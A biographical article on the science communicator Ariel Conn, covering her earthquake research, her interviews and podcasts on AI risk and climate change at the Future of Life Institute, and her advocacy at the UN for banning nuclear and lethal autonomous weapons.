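# Ariel Conn: science communicator and AI policy writer

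## Who is Ariel Conn, and how did she come to work on AI risk?

Ariel Conn is an American science communicator. From 2015 to 2019 she ran media and outreach for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. She wrote about the risks of artificial intelligence for the institute, hosted its podcast and spoke for it at the United Nations on nuclear and autonomous weapons. She has since led a research group on military AI at the IEEE Standards Association, part of an international engineers' organisation, and helped found organisations that work on global risks. Her degrees are in English, physics and geophysics, and she came to AI through communications work.

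Most public information about Conn's life before 2015 comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations she has worked with, including the Future of Life Institute's staff page, *Ariel Conn*, and a page by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. People usually supply their own text for such biographies, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The exceptions are two dated pieces of earthquake research.

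### The institute in 2015

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Its main subject is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even without mass death. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity but the survivors rebuilt, people in the field would call it a global catastrophic risk instead, a wider term for serious worldwide harm whether or not humanity would recover. AI is included because of the worry that researchers might build systems far more capable than people and then fail to control them.

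Conn's year-end newsletter for FLI, *2015*, reviewed the institute's work that year (Conn, 2015). In January it held a conference in Puerto Rico, where about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics discussed the future of AI. Essentially all of them signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Thousands of others later signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. At the end of the conference, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research grants. The institute received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July named 37 teams to share a first round of $7 million, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation.

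That was a lot of money for this field. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell put the annual budgets of two older groups working on the problem, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. Musk's gift would have funded either group for about ten years.

Conn also wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. This gives her employer a little too much credit, because the main American association of AI researchers had already convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09. Still, 37 newly funded teams made a real difference to such a small field.

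In July the institute published another open letter, this time calling for a global ban on developing offensive autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. For example, a commander might send a drone over an area to find and strike whatever its software classifies as a tank. A drone doesn't count as an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot picks every target, however much software it carries. UN diplomats call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Conn reported that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter, along with over 17,000 other people.

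Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. One protocol, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind. Governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

FLI was also trying to reach the general public, and in October 2015 it relaunched its website to carry news and research on AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Running the site required someone who could read about all four fields and explain them to outsiders, but not necessarily an AI researcher.

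### From advertising to earthquakes

Conn's first degree was in English. In *Ariel Conn*, an undated question-and-answer profile from the Future of Life Institute, she calls her path into the field "not very direct" and says she then worked in advertising and marketing for a few years, but she doesn't name an employer. GESDA, a science-diplomacy foundation in Geneva, lists two that could fit among the groups she has worked with in its own biography, also titled *Ariel Conn*. They are Goodby Silverstein & Partners, an advertising agency in San Francisco, and astrology.com, a horoscope website. GESDA gives no dates or job titles, so placing them in her advertising years is a guess.

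By her own account, Conn left advertising because a love of science drew her back to university. HCSS lists a B.S. in physics and an M.S. in geophysics, in addition to her B.A. in English. None of the biographies gives a university or year for any of these degrees, but a master's thesis places the M.S. at Virginia Tech in March 2013. The biographies do not mention the thesis, but the name, university, degree and subject all match.

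In her seismology thesis, *Q Models for Lg Wave Attenuation in the Central United States*, Conn (2013) worked out how quickly earthquake shaking dies away with distance, and whether it does so at the same rate in every direction. She used recordings of small to moderate earthquakes that struck Arkansas, Oklahoma and Texas between 2010 and 2012, just as the EarthScope Transportable Array, a large travelling network of seismometers, reached that part of the country. She studied the Lg phase, a train of waves that travels through the continental crust and often carries the strongest shaking a few hundred kilometres from an earthquake.

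It does not die away evenly. Waves heading southwest from Arkansas into central Texas, or south to the Gulf coast, weakened fast. Waves heading north hardly weakened at all, especially in northern Missouri and southern Iowa. Seismologists express this with a number called Q, the quality factor: the higher the Q, the less energy the rock absorbs. The strength of a wave falls with distance in proportion to exp(−πfR/Qv), where f is the frequency, R the distance and v the speed of the wave. Q itself changes with frequency, so a "Q model" is a formula for that change. Conn split the region into three and got these results:

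- **Great Plains:** Q = 692 × f^0.43.
- **Gulf Coastal Plain:** Q = 295 × f^0.645 for the deep rock, and a much lower 72 × f^0.32 for the soft sediment near the receiving station.
- **Midwest:** no realistic value between about 0.7 and 2 cycles per second, because the waves lost too little energy for her to measure one.

A wave at one cycle per second, moving at a typical 3.5 kilometres per second, would keep about half its strength after crossing 500 kilometres of the Great Plains, not counting the weakening that occurs as it spreads out. Over the same distance through the deep rock of the Gulf Coastal Plain, it would keep about a fifth, and the sediment would then weaken it further. An earthquake in Oklahoma can therefore shake a town to the north much harder than an equally distant town on the Gulf.

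Her supervisor, Martin Chapman, continued the work. In 2016 he and "A. Conn", almost certainly the same person, published a model of Lg waves in the Gulf Coastal Plain in the *Bulletin of the Seismological Society of America*. To help improve its national estimates of earthquake hazard, the U.S. Geological Survey later held a workshop on how the sediments of the Atlantic and Gulf coasts change the shaking that reaches the surface. Chapman presented the 2016 paper there as one of three behind his method for correcting those estimates. By the time the 2016 paper came out, Conn had left seismology and was writing for FLI.

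In the institute's profile, she says she studied earthquakes "for a couple of years" before combining her backgrounds in science communication. She may be referring to her master's degree. Her thesis covers earthquakes up to 2012 and she finished it in early 2013, which would fit.

The next two and a half years are the least documented part of her biography. She presumably did much of her work for scientific institutions then, though some of it could be earlier or later. HCSS and GESDA both name NASA, MIT, Virginia Tech and two US Department of Energy laboratories, the Idaho National Laboratory and the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Neither gives a date, a job title or an example of what she did. "Worked with" could mean a staff post, a research project or a single freelance article. The Future of Life Institute staff page describes her background as a mix of advertising, marketing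 and scientific research, which does not show which it was. No dated article of hers from those years has been found at Virginia Tech, MIT or the National Energy Technology Laboratory. She was probably already a science communicator when FLI hired her, given the job it gave her, but the only direct evidence is her own word and the biographies.

### Joining the institute

Conn says in her Future of Life Institute profile that she "discovered FLI" around the time of this move into science communication, and that she has worked on reducing existential risk ever since. She does not say how she came across it, and she describes no argument that persuaded her or moment when she began to worry about AI. The profile lists her field as existential risk, science communication and international weapons policy, without naming AI separately. As far as this account goes, she found an organisation whose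 work she wanted to do, and AI was one of the dangers it dealt with.

In the same profile, she gives women who want to enter the field advice that follows from her own career. She says nobody has to take the traditional route to the job they want, and she recommends learning to communicate. She thinks every branch of science needs more people who can tell a story in words or pictures, and that anyone who can build an "accurate and engaging narrative" around a scientific topic will find work more easily. Her complaints about the job are that the institute covered too many issues for anyone to keep up with, and that spending so much time on things that could be so devastating can be draining. She liked the people and the feeling that the work was helping.

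Conn was working at the Future of Life Institute by the autumn of 2015. The institute's archive of her writing goes back at least to 18 November of that year, when it published the *FLI November Newsletter*, which covered, among other things, a UN event on AI safety where Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke. A post titled "Improving AI's IQ" followed the next day. She may have started somewhat earlier, but these dates fall within weeks of the October relaunch, so the institute most likely wanted someone to write for the new site.

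From the start, her work had the breadth she complained of. By early January 2016 the Future of Life Institute archive had items under her name on the founding of OpenAI, climate change and a North Korean nuclear test. In December she had helped Krakovna and their colleague Richard Mallah organise a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, one of the field's main research conferences. The symposium brought her into contact with AI researchers within about a month of her first known newsletter. A year later, in an episode looking back on 2016, the institute's podcast presented her as one of the "founders and core team". She was part of the core team; the five founders had set up the institute before she joined.

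The Future of Life Institute staff page says Conn oversaw media and outreach from 2015 to 2019. The writing from November 2015 supports the start date, but the end date is less firm because the page gives no month. Doha Debates, a discussion programme that the Qatar Foundation produces, is also inconsistent about whether she had left. The heading of its page *Ariel Conn* calls her the institute's director of communications and outreach, while the text underneath calls her the former director. The simplest explanation is that someone updated the text but not the heading, so the discrepancy is not a reason to doubt that she left in 2019.

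Her title varies too. The staff page mentions only media and outreach, whereas the undated profile calls her Director of Communications/Outreach and Weapons Policy Advisor. A policy adviser helps to work out an organisation's positions, which a communications director then explains to the public. It is unclear when the institute added the advisory role. Doha Debates describes her as an AI policy specialist on lethal autonomous weapons, with a particular focus on the US Department of Defense's policy and the CCW.

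## What did she write and broadcast at the Future of Life Institute?

At the institute, Conn mostly interviewed experts on AI, climate change and weapons, then turned their answers into podcast episodes or articles for the website. She seldom argued for her own position in the articles, but she gave her opinions more freely on the podcast.

### The Asilomar articles

In January 2017 FLI held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for making AI safe and beneficial. Many are a single sentence, so two people can sign the same one and interpret it differently. For her main writing project that year, Conn took the principles one at a time and asked researchers what they thought.

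Conn started with long interviews. Her *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), with the Montreal computer scientist, came out on 19 January, and the Future of Life Institute's *Author* archive lists others with Toby Walsh, Dan Weld, Bart Selman and Patrick Lin by mid-April. Weld, Selman, Anca Dragan and Roman Yampolskiy appear in all three articles she published in March. The series was weekly at first, a pace that would have finished it by the summer, but she was still adding to it the following January with *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (2018).

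In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017), Conn discussed the principle that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Everyone she quoted wanted to avoid one, but they feared different things. Walsh, who had led the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, worried about "stupid AI", meaning weapons already on their way that can't tell a soldier from a civilian. Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, thought a race would probably end in an existential catastrophe. Conn took a position too, calling autonomous weapons a new class of weapon of mass destruction, though that label fits a swarm of cheap drones better than a single robot tank.

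Weld, of the University of Washington, made the best objection in the article. He said it takes two to race, so each side can deny that it is racing and claim that it only wants more accurate weapons. He asked what force the principle had. Dragan, of Berkeley, assumed the answer would involve international treaties, which could at least spell out what each side must not do. Selman, of Cornell, wanted countries to discuss the dangers as they had with atomic and biological weapons, though he doubted that "should be avoided" meant "can be avoided". Conn wrote that UN talks would likely lead to negotiations on a ban or restrictions. That was too hopeful, because in September 2026 ministers at a forum in New York were still calling on governments to start negotiating.

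A week later Conn published *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (2017), on the principle that people should share the prosperity from AI broadly. She reported unanimous agreement that AI must not benefit only a few, but Guruduth Banavar of IBM wanted to change the principle's wording so that prosperity would be "available as an opportunity" to as many people as possible. A company could satisfy his version by offering everyone a training course, even if its shareholders kept most of the money. Yampolskiy expected AI to take every job, which would make retraining useless and leave people dependent on a share of the proceeds. Walsh thought most technologies raise the problem of inequality, though he expected AI to make it worse. Conn put Banavar under the heading "Broad Agreement" and didn't point out how much his change would alter the principle.

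The disagreement is easier to see in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), which discusses another principle: that efforts to reduce AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact means the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Conn interviewed six people and grouped them by how comfortable they were with the principle.

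Yampolskiy and Selman were happy with it. Both said that even a small probability matters when the harm is so large, and Selman was "quite certain" that the risk wasn't zero. Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thought the arithmetic could go wrong here. He imagined a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so if the catastrophe killed all of them, the expected toll would be 75, about as many as die on the world's roads in half an hour, which wouldn't mislead anyone. But if you also count a trillion potential future people, the expected toll rises above 10,000, and it grows with the number of future people you assume. So Lin's objection matters mainly if future generations count, as many people who worry about existential risk think they do.

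Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a different complaint, that attention should go where it is most useful, which isn't always where the risk is biggest. Suppose one risk has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths and another 100, and a year's work would cut the bigger risk by 0.1 percent or the smaller by 10 percent. That year would save one life if spent on the bigger risk and ten if spent on the smaller. Soares was right, and this is a flaw in using the principle to decide where effort should go.

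Weld accepted the principle but was uneasy about its premise that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk. He thought a system's power to act was a more immediate danger than its intelligence. His example was an automated trading system at the firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go, was far more intelligent but couldn't hurt anyone. He supported research on more general AI, but he feared it would distract people from harms likely to arrive sooner.

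Conn wrote about AI races again in August, this time between companies, in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017). Susan Craw, an AI professor, doubted that anyone could police cooperation on safety. John Havens, of the engineers' organisation IEEE, thought companies would gain from careful safety work because it builds trust and leads to better products. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene said the only reason to race at the expense of safety was to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. That claim is too strong, because a company might also race if it believes a less careful rival would otherwise develop the technology first, or because competitors "will crush you", as Elon Musk put it in a remark Conn quoted.

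None of these people responded to one another. Conn set their comments side by side and ended each article with questions for the reader, so a newcomer could learn what the experts disagreed about but got little help deciding who was right. Her choice of experts also kept the range of views narrow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI March, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the people she interviewed about the risk principle had signed the Asilomar principles. Even Weld, the closest to a sceptic in that article, endorsed the principle. Including someone who had refused to sign would have been more useful.

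### The podcast

Conn was hosting podcasts within about a month of her first known newsletter. On 18 December 2015 she interviewed Seth Baum, head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, about the Paris climate agreement. Four days later FLI published the interview as an article, Conn's *Were the Paris Climate Talks a Success?* (2015), and as a podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Climate interview with Seth Baum* (2015). Episodes were irregular at first, with a six-month gap in 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Content sequence*. The podcast was monthly from December 2016.

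Conn usually had two guests, though the cosmologist Martin Rees was her only guest in *On the Future*. Her subjects included the law and ethics of AI, climate change, and nuclear and autonomous weapons. An early episode, listed under *AI Breakthroughs With Ian Goodfellow And Richard Mallah*, was about whether an earthquake could threaten all of humanity, a question related to her earlier research.

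In *Transcript* (2017), a conversation about the previous year's progress in AI, Conn asked Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, to explain neural networks and how people train them. Goodfellow compared training to walking down into a valley, taking the steepest way down at each step, where lower ground means fewer mistakes. Finding the steepest way down is hard because the network has a huge number of connections to adjust, so an algorithm called backpropagation calculates it. An AI researcher might have skipped such basic questions and lost many listeners. Conn also mentioned that she had become more interested in AI in 2014 and 2015, which is the closest she comes to dating her interest in the subject.

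She sometimes opened conversations with her own argument. In August 2016 she brought Baum together with Dario Amodei, who had just moved to OpenAI and is now chief executive of Anthropic. Conn's *Transcript* (2016) begins with her account of watching four White House symposia on AI that summer. She said speakers kept insisting that nobody should discuss long-term dangers, then described research on control, transparency and bias, which would also matter for advanced AI. She also disagreed with Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn replied that overpopulation is a real problem and suggested solving it now to avoid having it again later.

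This doesn't quite answer Ng, who argued that nobody can usefully solve a problem that doesn't exist yet. Amodei had a better answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he and his co-authors had just published, used failures that could happen in current or near-future systems. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room gains nothing by avoiding a vase in its path. Amodei thought researchers should stick to cases like this for now, and that this would better prepare them for more powerful systems. His argument supports Conn's view that short-term and long-term safety overlap, and it doesn't depend on predicting what advanced AI will be like. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours later recommended the interview to its listeners in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*.

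### Her colleagues

Several of Conn's colleagues appeared on the show. Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, joined her and Goodfellow to review AI in 2016. He returned a year later with Chelsea Finn of Berkeley for the Future of Life Institute's *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (2018), which Tucker Davey edited. Her guests for the 2018 review were two outside researchers, Yampolskiy and David Krueger, according to the Future of Life Institute show notes. In August 2017, she interviewed Max Tegmark, the institute's president, about his book *Life 3.0*, and the Future of Life Institute (2017) also published a transcript. She told him that many AI researchers were still telling people not to worry.

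Lucas Perry appeared as a guest alongside Conn before he became a host himself. In 2016 the two recorded a discussion of nuclear deterrence, and he joined the staff's review of the year in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016). By 2019 he was hosting the AI Alignment Podcast, about how to make AI systems pursue what people want. It was more technical and philosophical than Conn's show. His guests that year included Jan Leike, who led a DeepMind team working on the problem. The two hosts seem to have planned their shows separately, since Conn says in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Podcast* episode on China with Helen Toner and Elsa Kania that she and Perry had picked the same theme that month "by sheer coincidence".

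### Her doubts about technology

Conn wanted *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), an episode for the Future of Life Institute, to be optimistic. She dropped her usual format and interviewed six people over a few days, then merged the recordings. Her guests were Tegmark; his co-founder Anthony Aguirre; the entrepreneur Gaia Dempsey; Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which promotes new technologies; the podcaster Josh Clark; and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. She began by asking whether technology could solve today's problems.

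Conn's own answer was only a partial yes. Dempsey said that technology should serve its users' deeper interests, and not just its maker's commercial interests. Conn checked that she had understood Dempsey, because she too worried that companies were too focused on profit and that not enough people understood what was happening. She told Dempsey that she was "a little bit skeptical" of relying on technology alone, and asked how to combine it with things like teaching critical thinking. When Aguirre listed products that people want now and regret later, such as drugs and sugary food, Conn added "social media". She also pointed out to Duettmann, who hoped that digital tools would help people cooperate, that access to such tools is very unequal.

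Tegmark gave her a good example when he said that the technology to end poverty already exists, yet people still starve. But Aguirre made a strong case that technology can help even when a problem is mainly political. He said governments have struggled for decades to accept the upfront cost of dealing with global warming, and a very cheap, powerful battery would make that much easier. More people would also give up meat if a substitute were cheaper and just as tasty. Conn could accept all of this, since she had said only that technology wasn't enough.

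### Not Cool

Conn's last big project at the institute was *Not Cool*, a podcast series about climate change. In the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019), she says that the climate news had overwhelmed her that spring, and that she at first planned to talk to five or six scientists to find out what was really going on. Revathi Kumar's *FLI November, 2019 Newsletter* (2019) lists 26 interviews with 31 people. They came out about twice a week between September and November and covered subjects from ocean acidification to finance and misinformation.

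The Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Prologue* (2019) explains that the series was made because the news kept getting worse while the solutions remained vague. It adds that climate change differs from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons in that ordinary people can start doing something about it at once. By the epilogue, Conn emphasised politics more. She said that alternatives to most fossil-fuel technologies already existed, but the political will to use them was missing. She promised to eat less meat, buy an electric bike and move her money out of a credit union that supported fossil fuels, but noted that she had wind-powered electricity and kerbside composting because of policies that her utility and her town had adopted.

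She had already asked whether climate change was an existential risk in a monthly episode that summer. Her guests were Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and CSER's *FLI Podcast* (2019) summarises their case. They thought it might make sense to study climate change as an existential threat because it could damage the systems that civilisation depends on. They discussed a "global systems death spiral", in which damage to one system, such as food production, destabilises the others. On this view, climate change could be an existential risk even if heat alone would never kill everyone. This is a reason to study the possibility, but it doesn't show that collapse is likely or would be permanent.

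*Not Cool* used the word "existential" more loosely. In *Not Cool Ep 4* (2019), Jessica Troni, who led the UN Environment Programme's climate adaptation work, said that warming beyond 1.5°C was an existential threat to small island states because their people would have to leave. That would be a disaster for those countries, but it isn't an existential risk to humanity. Troni also said that scientists couldn't tell what would happen beyond 2°C, but they do publish projections for 3°C and 4°C, with greater uncertainty. Conn didn't question either point. She was good at getting experts to explain themselves, but she didn't often challenge them. At the end, she asked whether the problem was solvable, and Troni said "definitely", a conclusion Conn also reached in her epilogue.

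### Audience and handover

The best audience figures are in Kumar's November newsletter, which reports that FLI's three podcasts regularly ranked in the top 100 of Apple's technology category in 2019 and that its website averaged 72,000 visitors a month. These figures cover the whole site and Perry's podcast as well as Conn's two, so they don't measure her own audience. *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* (2020), also by Kumar, lists the most popular episodes of 2019. On the main podcast, they were one on the side effects of climate change and one on applying AI safety and ethics. On *Not Cool*, they were Tim Lenton on climate tipping points and John Cook on misinformation.

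Conn was leaving by then. In *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter*, Kumar (2019) thanked her for hosting the podcast "for the last several years" and announced that Perry would take over. Perry was already hosting that month's episode, an interview with Aguirre about his book, while Conn finished the climate series.

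## What did she do about nuclear and autonomous weapons?

Conn's work at the United Nations was mostly communications aimed at diplomats. She helped bring them open letters, a video and speeches on behalf of scientists, first on nuclear weapons in New York and then on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

### The nuclear ban talks

In October 2016, 123 countries voted to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the talks opened in New York the following March. FLI gathered signatures from more than 3,000 scientists, including 29 Nobel laureates, for an open letter supporting the talks. On 27 March 2017 it delivered the letter to Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, who presided over them.

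In its March newsletter, the Future of Life Institute credits Conn, Lucas Perry, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Max Tegmark jointly for the work in New York. Besides presenting the letter, the team held a side event on divestment, which means persuading investors to sell their shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, and co-hosted a reception for scientists, diplomats and campaigners. It isn't clear who did what. On her own, Conn wrote an article about the talks and discussed them with law students at Rutgers. She also interviewed supporters, including Congresswoman Barbara Lee and the Nobel laureate Martin Chalfie, for half of the institute's podcast episode *Creative AI with Mark Riedl & Scientists Support a Nuclear Ban*.

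Conn and Perry returned in June for the second round. By then the letter had over 3,700 signatures from 100 countries, according to Kumar (2017) in *FLI June, 2017 Newsletter*. They displayed a poster with every signatory's name and showed delegates a five-minute video in which former US defence secretary William Perry and four Nobel laureates backed the ban.

The letter argued that scientists have a special responsibility for nuclear weapons because scientists invented them. In the March newsletter, the Future of Life Institute explained that a ban was meant to stigmatise the weapons, as the landmine ban had stigmatised landmines and, in the institute's view, pushed the superpowers to slash their stocks. Nobody expected a treaty to make nuclear weapons vanish.

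In July 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries took part or has since joined, so the treaty does not bind them. Conn raised this problem with two campaigners in the Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017). Moyes, who runs Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, said the treaty would change the legal background and so allow more pressure on nuclear-armed countries in the long run. Struyk, of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, said it made people talk again about what the weapons do.

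Divestment is the most concrete version of this argument, because a pension fund can sell its shares in a warhead manufacturer regardless of the US government's position on the treaty. But a government that wants warheads can pay its contractors enough that they don't need those investors.

The comparison with landmines is also weak. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explained why a year later on Conn's podcast, in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Most countries have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their far more terrible bombs because governments think they have more military value. Landmines are much easier to give up. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. Stigma probably restrains governments,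 but less when they are frightened.

### "Slaughterbots" and the pledge

In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to find and kill chosen people. Its release coincided with the first meeting of the CCW's group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Davey (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reported about 60 million views by the end of April 2018. There is no known record of Conn working on the film, but she ran the institute's outreach and may well have helped to publicise it.

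Conn promoted the institute's July 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons on her podcast that month. Signatories promised not to help anyone develop, make, sell or use these weapons, and called on governments to pass laws against them. By then, over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed, including Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Conn was also due to present the pledge to diplomats in Geneva in August, according to a notice from Pressenza, a news agency that belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It is not known who wrote the pledge.

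Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, told Conn that the pledge sent governments a powerful message. She also praised Google's new promise not to develop AI for weapons, which the company dropped in February 2025. Signers of the pledge can also change their minds, and a weapons company can hire engineers who never signed. The pledge was more useful as evidence that many AI researchers wanted a law, and Conn used it that way at the UN.

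### Pretoria and Geneva

In August 2018, Conn helped to organise and moderate a two-day meeting in Pretoria for UN delegates from South Africa and the surrounding region. The meeting covered the nuclear ban treaty and autonomous weapons (Kumar, 2018, *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*). Conn also gave a talk on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The topic suited the audience because, under this theory, a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere could starve people in countries that had nothing to do with it. These countries' support also mattered because the treaty needed 50 ratifications to take effect, a number it reached in 2020.

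Later that month she went to Geneva for the CCW talks. On a panel hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, she spoke about scientists' support for a ban. A few days later she read a statement to the delegates on FLI's behalf.

In the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018), Conn mostly presented other people's arguments. She first spoke for nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers, in words taken largely from the institute's 2015 open letter. They said that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that if one major power pushed ahead, the others would almost certainly follow. They also said that because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and would eventually reach terrorists,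 dictators and warlords who wanted to kill a particular ethnic group.

The researchers admitted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned them, but said it would also make it easier to start a war. They thought AI could protect people on the battlefield without new tools for killing. They also worried about their field's reputation. Most chemists don't want to build chemical weapons, they said, and most AI researchers don't want to build AI weapons or see others provoke a public backlash by doing so.

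Conn then told delegates about the pledge and an appeal from 137 heads of AI and robotics companies, who warned that there was little time to act. She ended by offering scientists' help with technical questions about definitions and human control.

The researchers' best point was that autonomous weapons would be cheap, but this also makes a ban hard to enforce. Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant, whereas a drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one with a remote pilot, and a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

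The following year, delegates in Geneva could negotiate a ban, work on a legally non-binding political declaration, or continue their discussions. Pressenza listed 26 governments that wanted a ban and five that rejected negotiating any new law: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was among the 26 but wanted to ban only the weapons' use, not their development. Because the CCW needs consensus, the five could block the others, and Kumar reported that the same discussions looked likely to continue in 2019.

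### What "meaningful human control" means

Much of the UN debate is about "meaningful human control", a phrase Moyes coined. When Conn asked him about it in July 2018, she borrowed an example from the researcher Heather Roff. Nobody expects a military commander to walk into a hangar and find that the planes have gone to war by themselves. Somebody will always have launched the weapon, so human involvement alone can't be enough to count as meaningful control.

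Moyes agreed. He said that someone who presses a button because a computer tells them to, with no idea what is happening, doesn't have real control either. A commander needs to understand where the weapon is likely to strike and what else is there. Some existing weapons search a small area for the heat of an armoured vehicle shortly after launch, which he said was relatively accepted. He worried about the same kind of weapon searching a much bigger area for much longer.

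Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find tanks in an empty valley during the next minute. She has a good idea of what it might hit. If it searches a province for eight hours instead, refugees may have filled the road by the time it fires, and she won't know. The laws of war require her to judge, for each attack, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If eight hours of strikes count as a single attack, she makes that judgement once, before most of the relevant facts exist. Moyes thought this would leave the law close to meaningless.

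Scharre had tried to write rules like this at the Pentagon and found it hard. He thought a missile that searches one kilometre for one minute is still under human control, while one that searches 1,000 kilometres for eight hours is completely different. It was harder to say whether the limit should be two minutes, ten or twenty, and the answer could differ a lot between tanks in a city and ships on the open sea.

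This doesn't defeat the principle, since speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary and vary from road to road. But governments can easily claim to agree with it while doing what they like. Wareham said some of them counted good programming and a legal review of the weapon as human control, a standard nearly any weapon could meet. Her campaign wanted people to keep control of both selecting a target and firing at it.

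### Would a ban work?

Conn told Scharre that she personally supported a ban but thought the issue was very complicated. Most of her guests also favored a ban. Of the six experts in the July 2018 episode, only Scharre had serious doubts about one. In another episode, which she recorded at a CCW meeting, the Future of Life Institute had a physician, a lawyer and two human rights specialists give their strongest arguments against letting algorithms decide to kill.

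In July 2018, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch made the main case for banning autonomous weapons. She said that once the weapons exist, some will end up with people who ignore the law, and that allowing them only in certain circumstances depends on everyone who has them obeying the rules. She also said a ban creates a stigma that can influence even governments that don't join it. FLI had made the same argument about nuclear weapons.

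Toby Walsh repeated the worry about "stupid AI" that he had raised with Conn in 2017, but he thought later weapons might work very well. Somebody could then remove any ethical safeguards the designers had built in. He also worried about anonymous attacks, because if you shoot down a drone with no radio link to a base, you may never find out who sent it. He feared that an attack on South Korea could escalate into nuclear war.

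The best argument against a ban is that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Conn raised it with Struyk and Moyes in 2017. Struyk replied that earlier weapons had failed to live up to similar promises, and asked how supporters would feel if someone used autonomous weapons against their own soldiers. Her first point is a good reason to be sceptical, but her second doesn't answer the argument, because people dislike being attacked with any weapon. If autonomous weapons did halve civilian deaths, banning them would lead to more civilians being killed.

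Moyes had a better reply. He doubted that anyone can reliably sort people into those who may be killed and those who may not, and he thought it dangerous to build such labels into software. A machine could hit exactly the targets its programmers specified and still kill the wrong people. But human soldiers also work from bad intelligence, so this doesn't show that machines would do worse. Whether they would is an empirical question, and in 2018 there was hardly any evidence. Scharre knew of only a few weapons that fitted his definition of autonomous, such as Israel's Harpy, which looks for radars, not people.

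Scharre was not enthusiastic about autonomous weapons either. He thought that humans add a lot to decisions about killing, and that weapons with no human control over targeting would probably not improve war. But he doubted that countries would agree to a ban and stick to it. They have armies because they don't trust each other, so each would worry that the others were cheating.

Scharre had studied attempts to ban weapons as far back as ancient India, and found that clear rules last better than complicated ones. In the Second World War, the European powers had huge stocks of mustard gas but didn't use it on each other's armies. They also began the war trying to bomb only military targets and not cities. Then a German bomber strayed off course and hit central London, Churchill had Berlin bombed in return, and Hitler announced the Blitz. Unlike the simple rule against gas, the rule on bombing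 could break down by accident because it still allowed some bombing. Scharre therefore thought a rule that allowed autonomous weapons only outside populated areas was unlikely to hold.

He also doubted that the campaign could repeat its success with landmines, because landmines were maiming people every day while the victims of autonomous weapons were still hypothetical. When he explained the FLI pledge to someone in a CNN break room, he ended up saying that some AI scientists had promised not to build killer robots, which sounded like science fiction.

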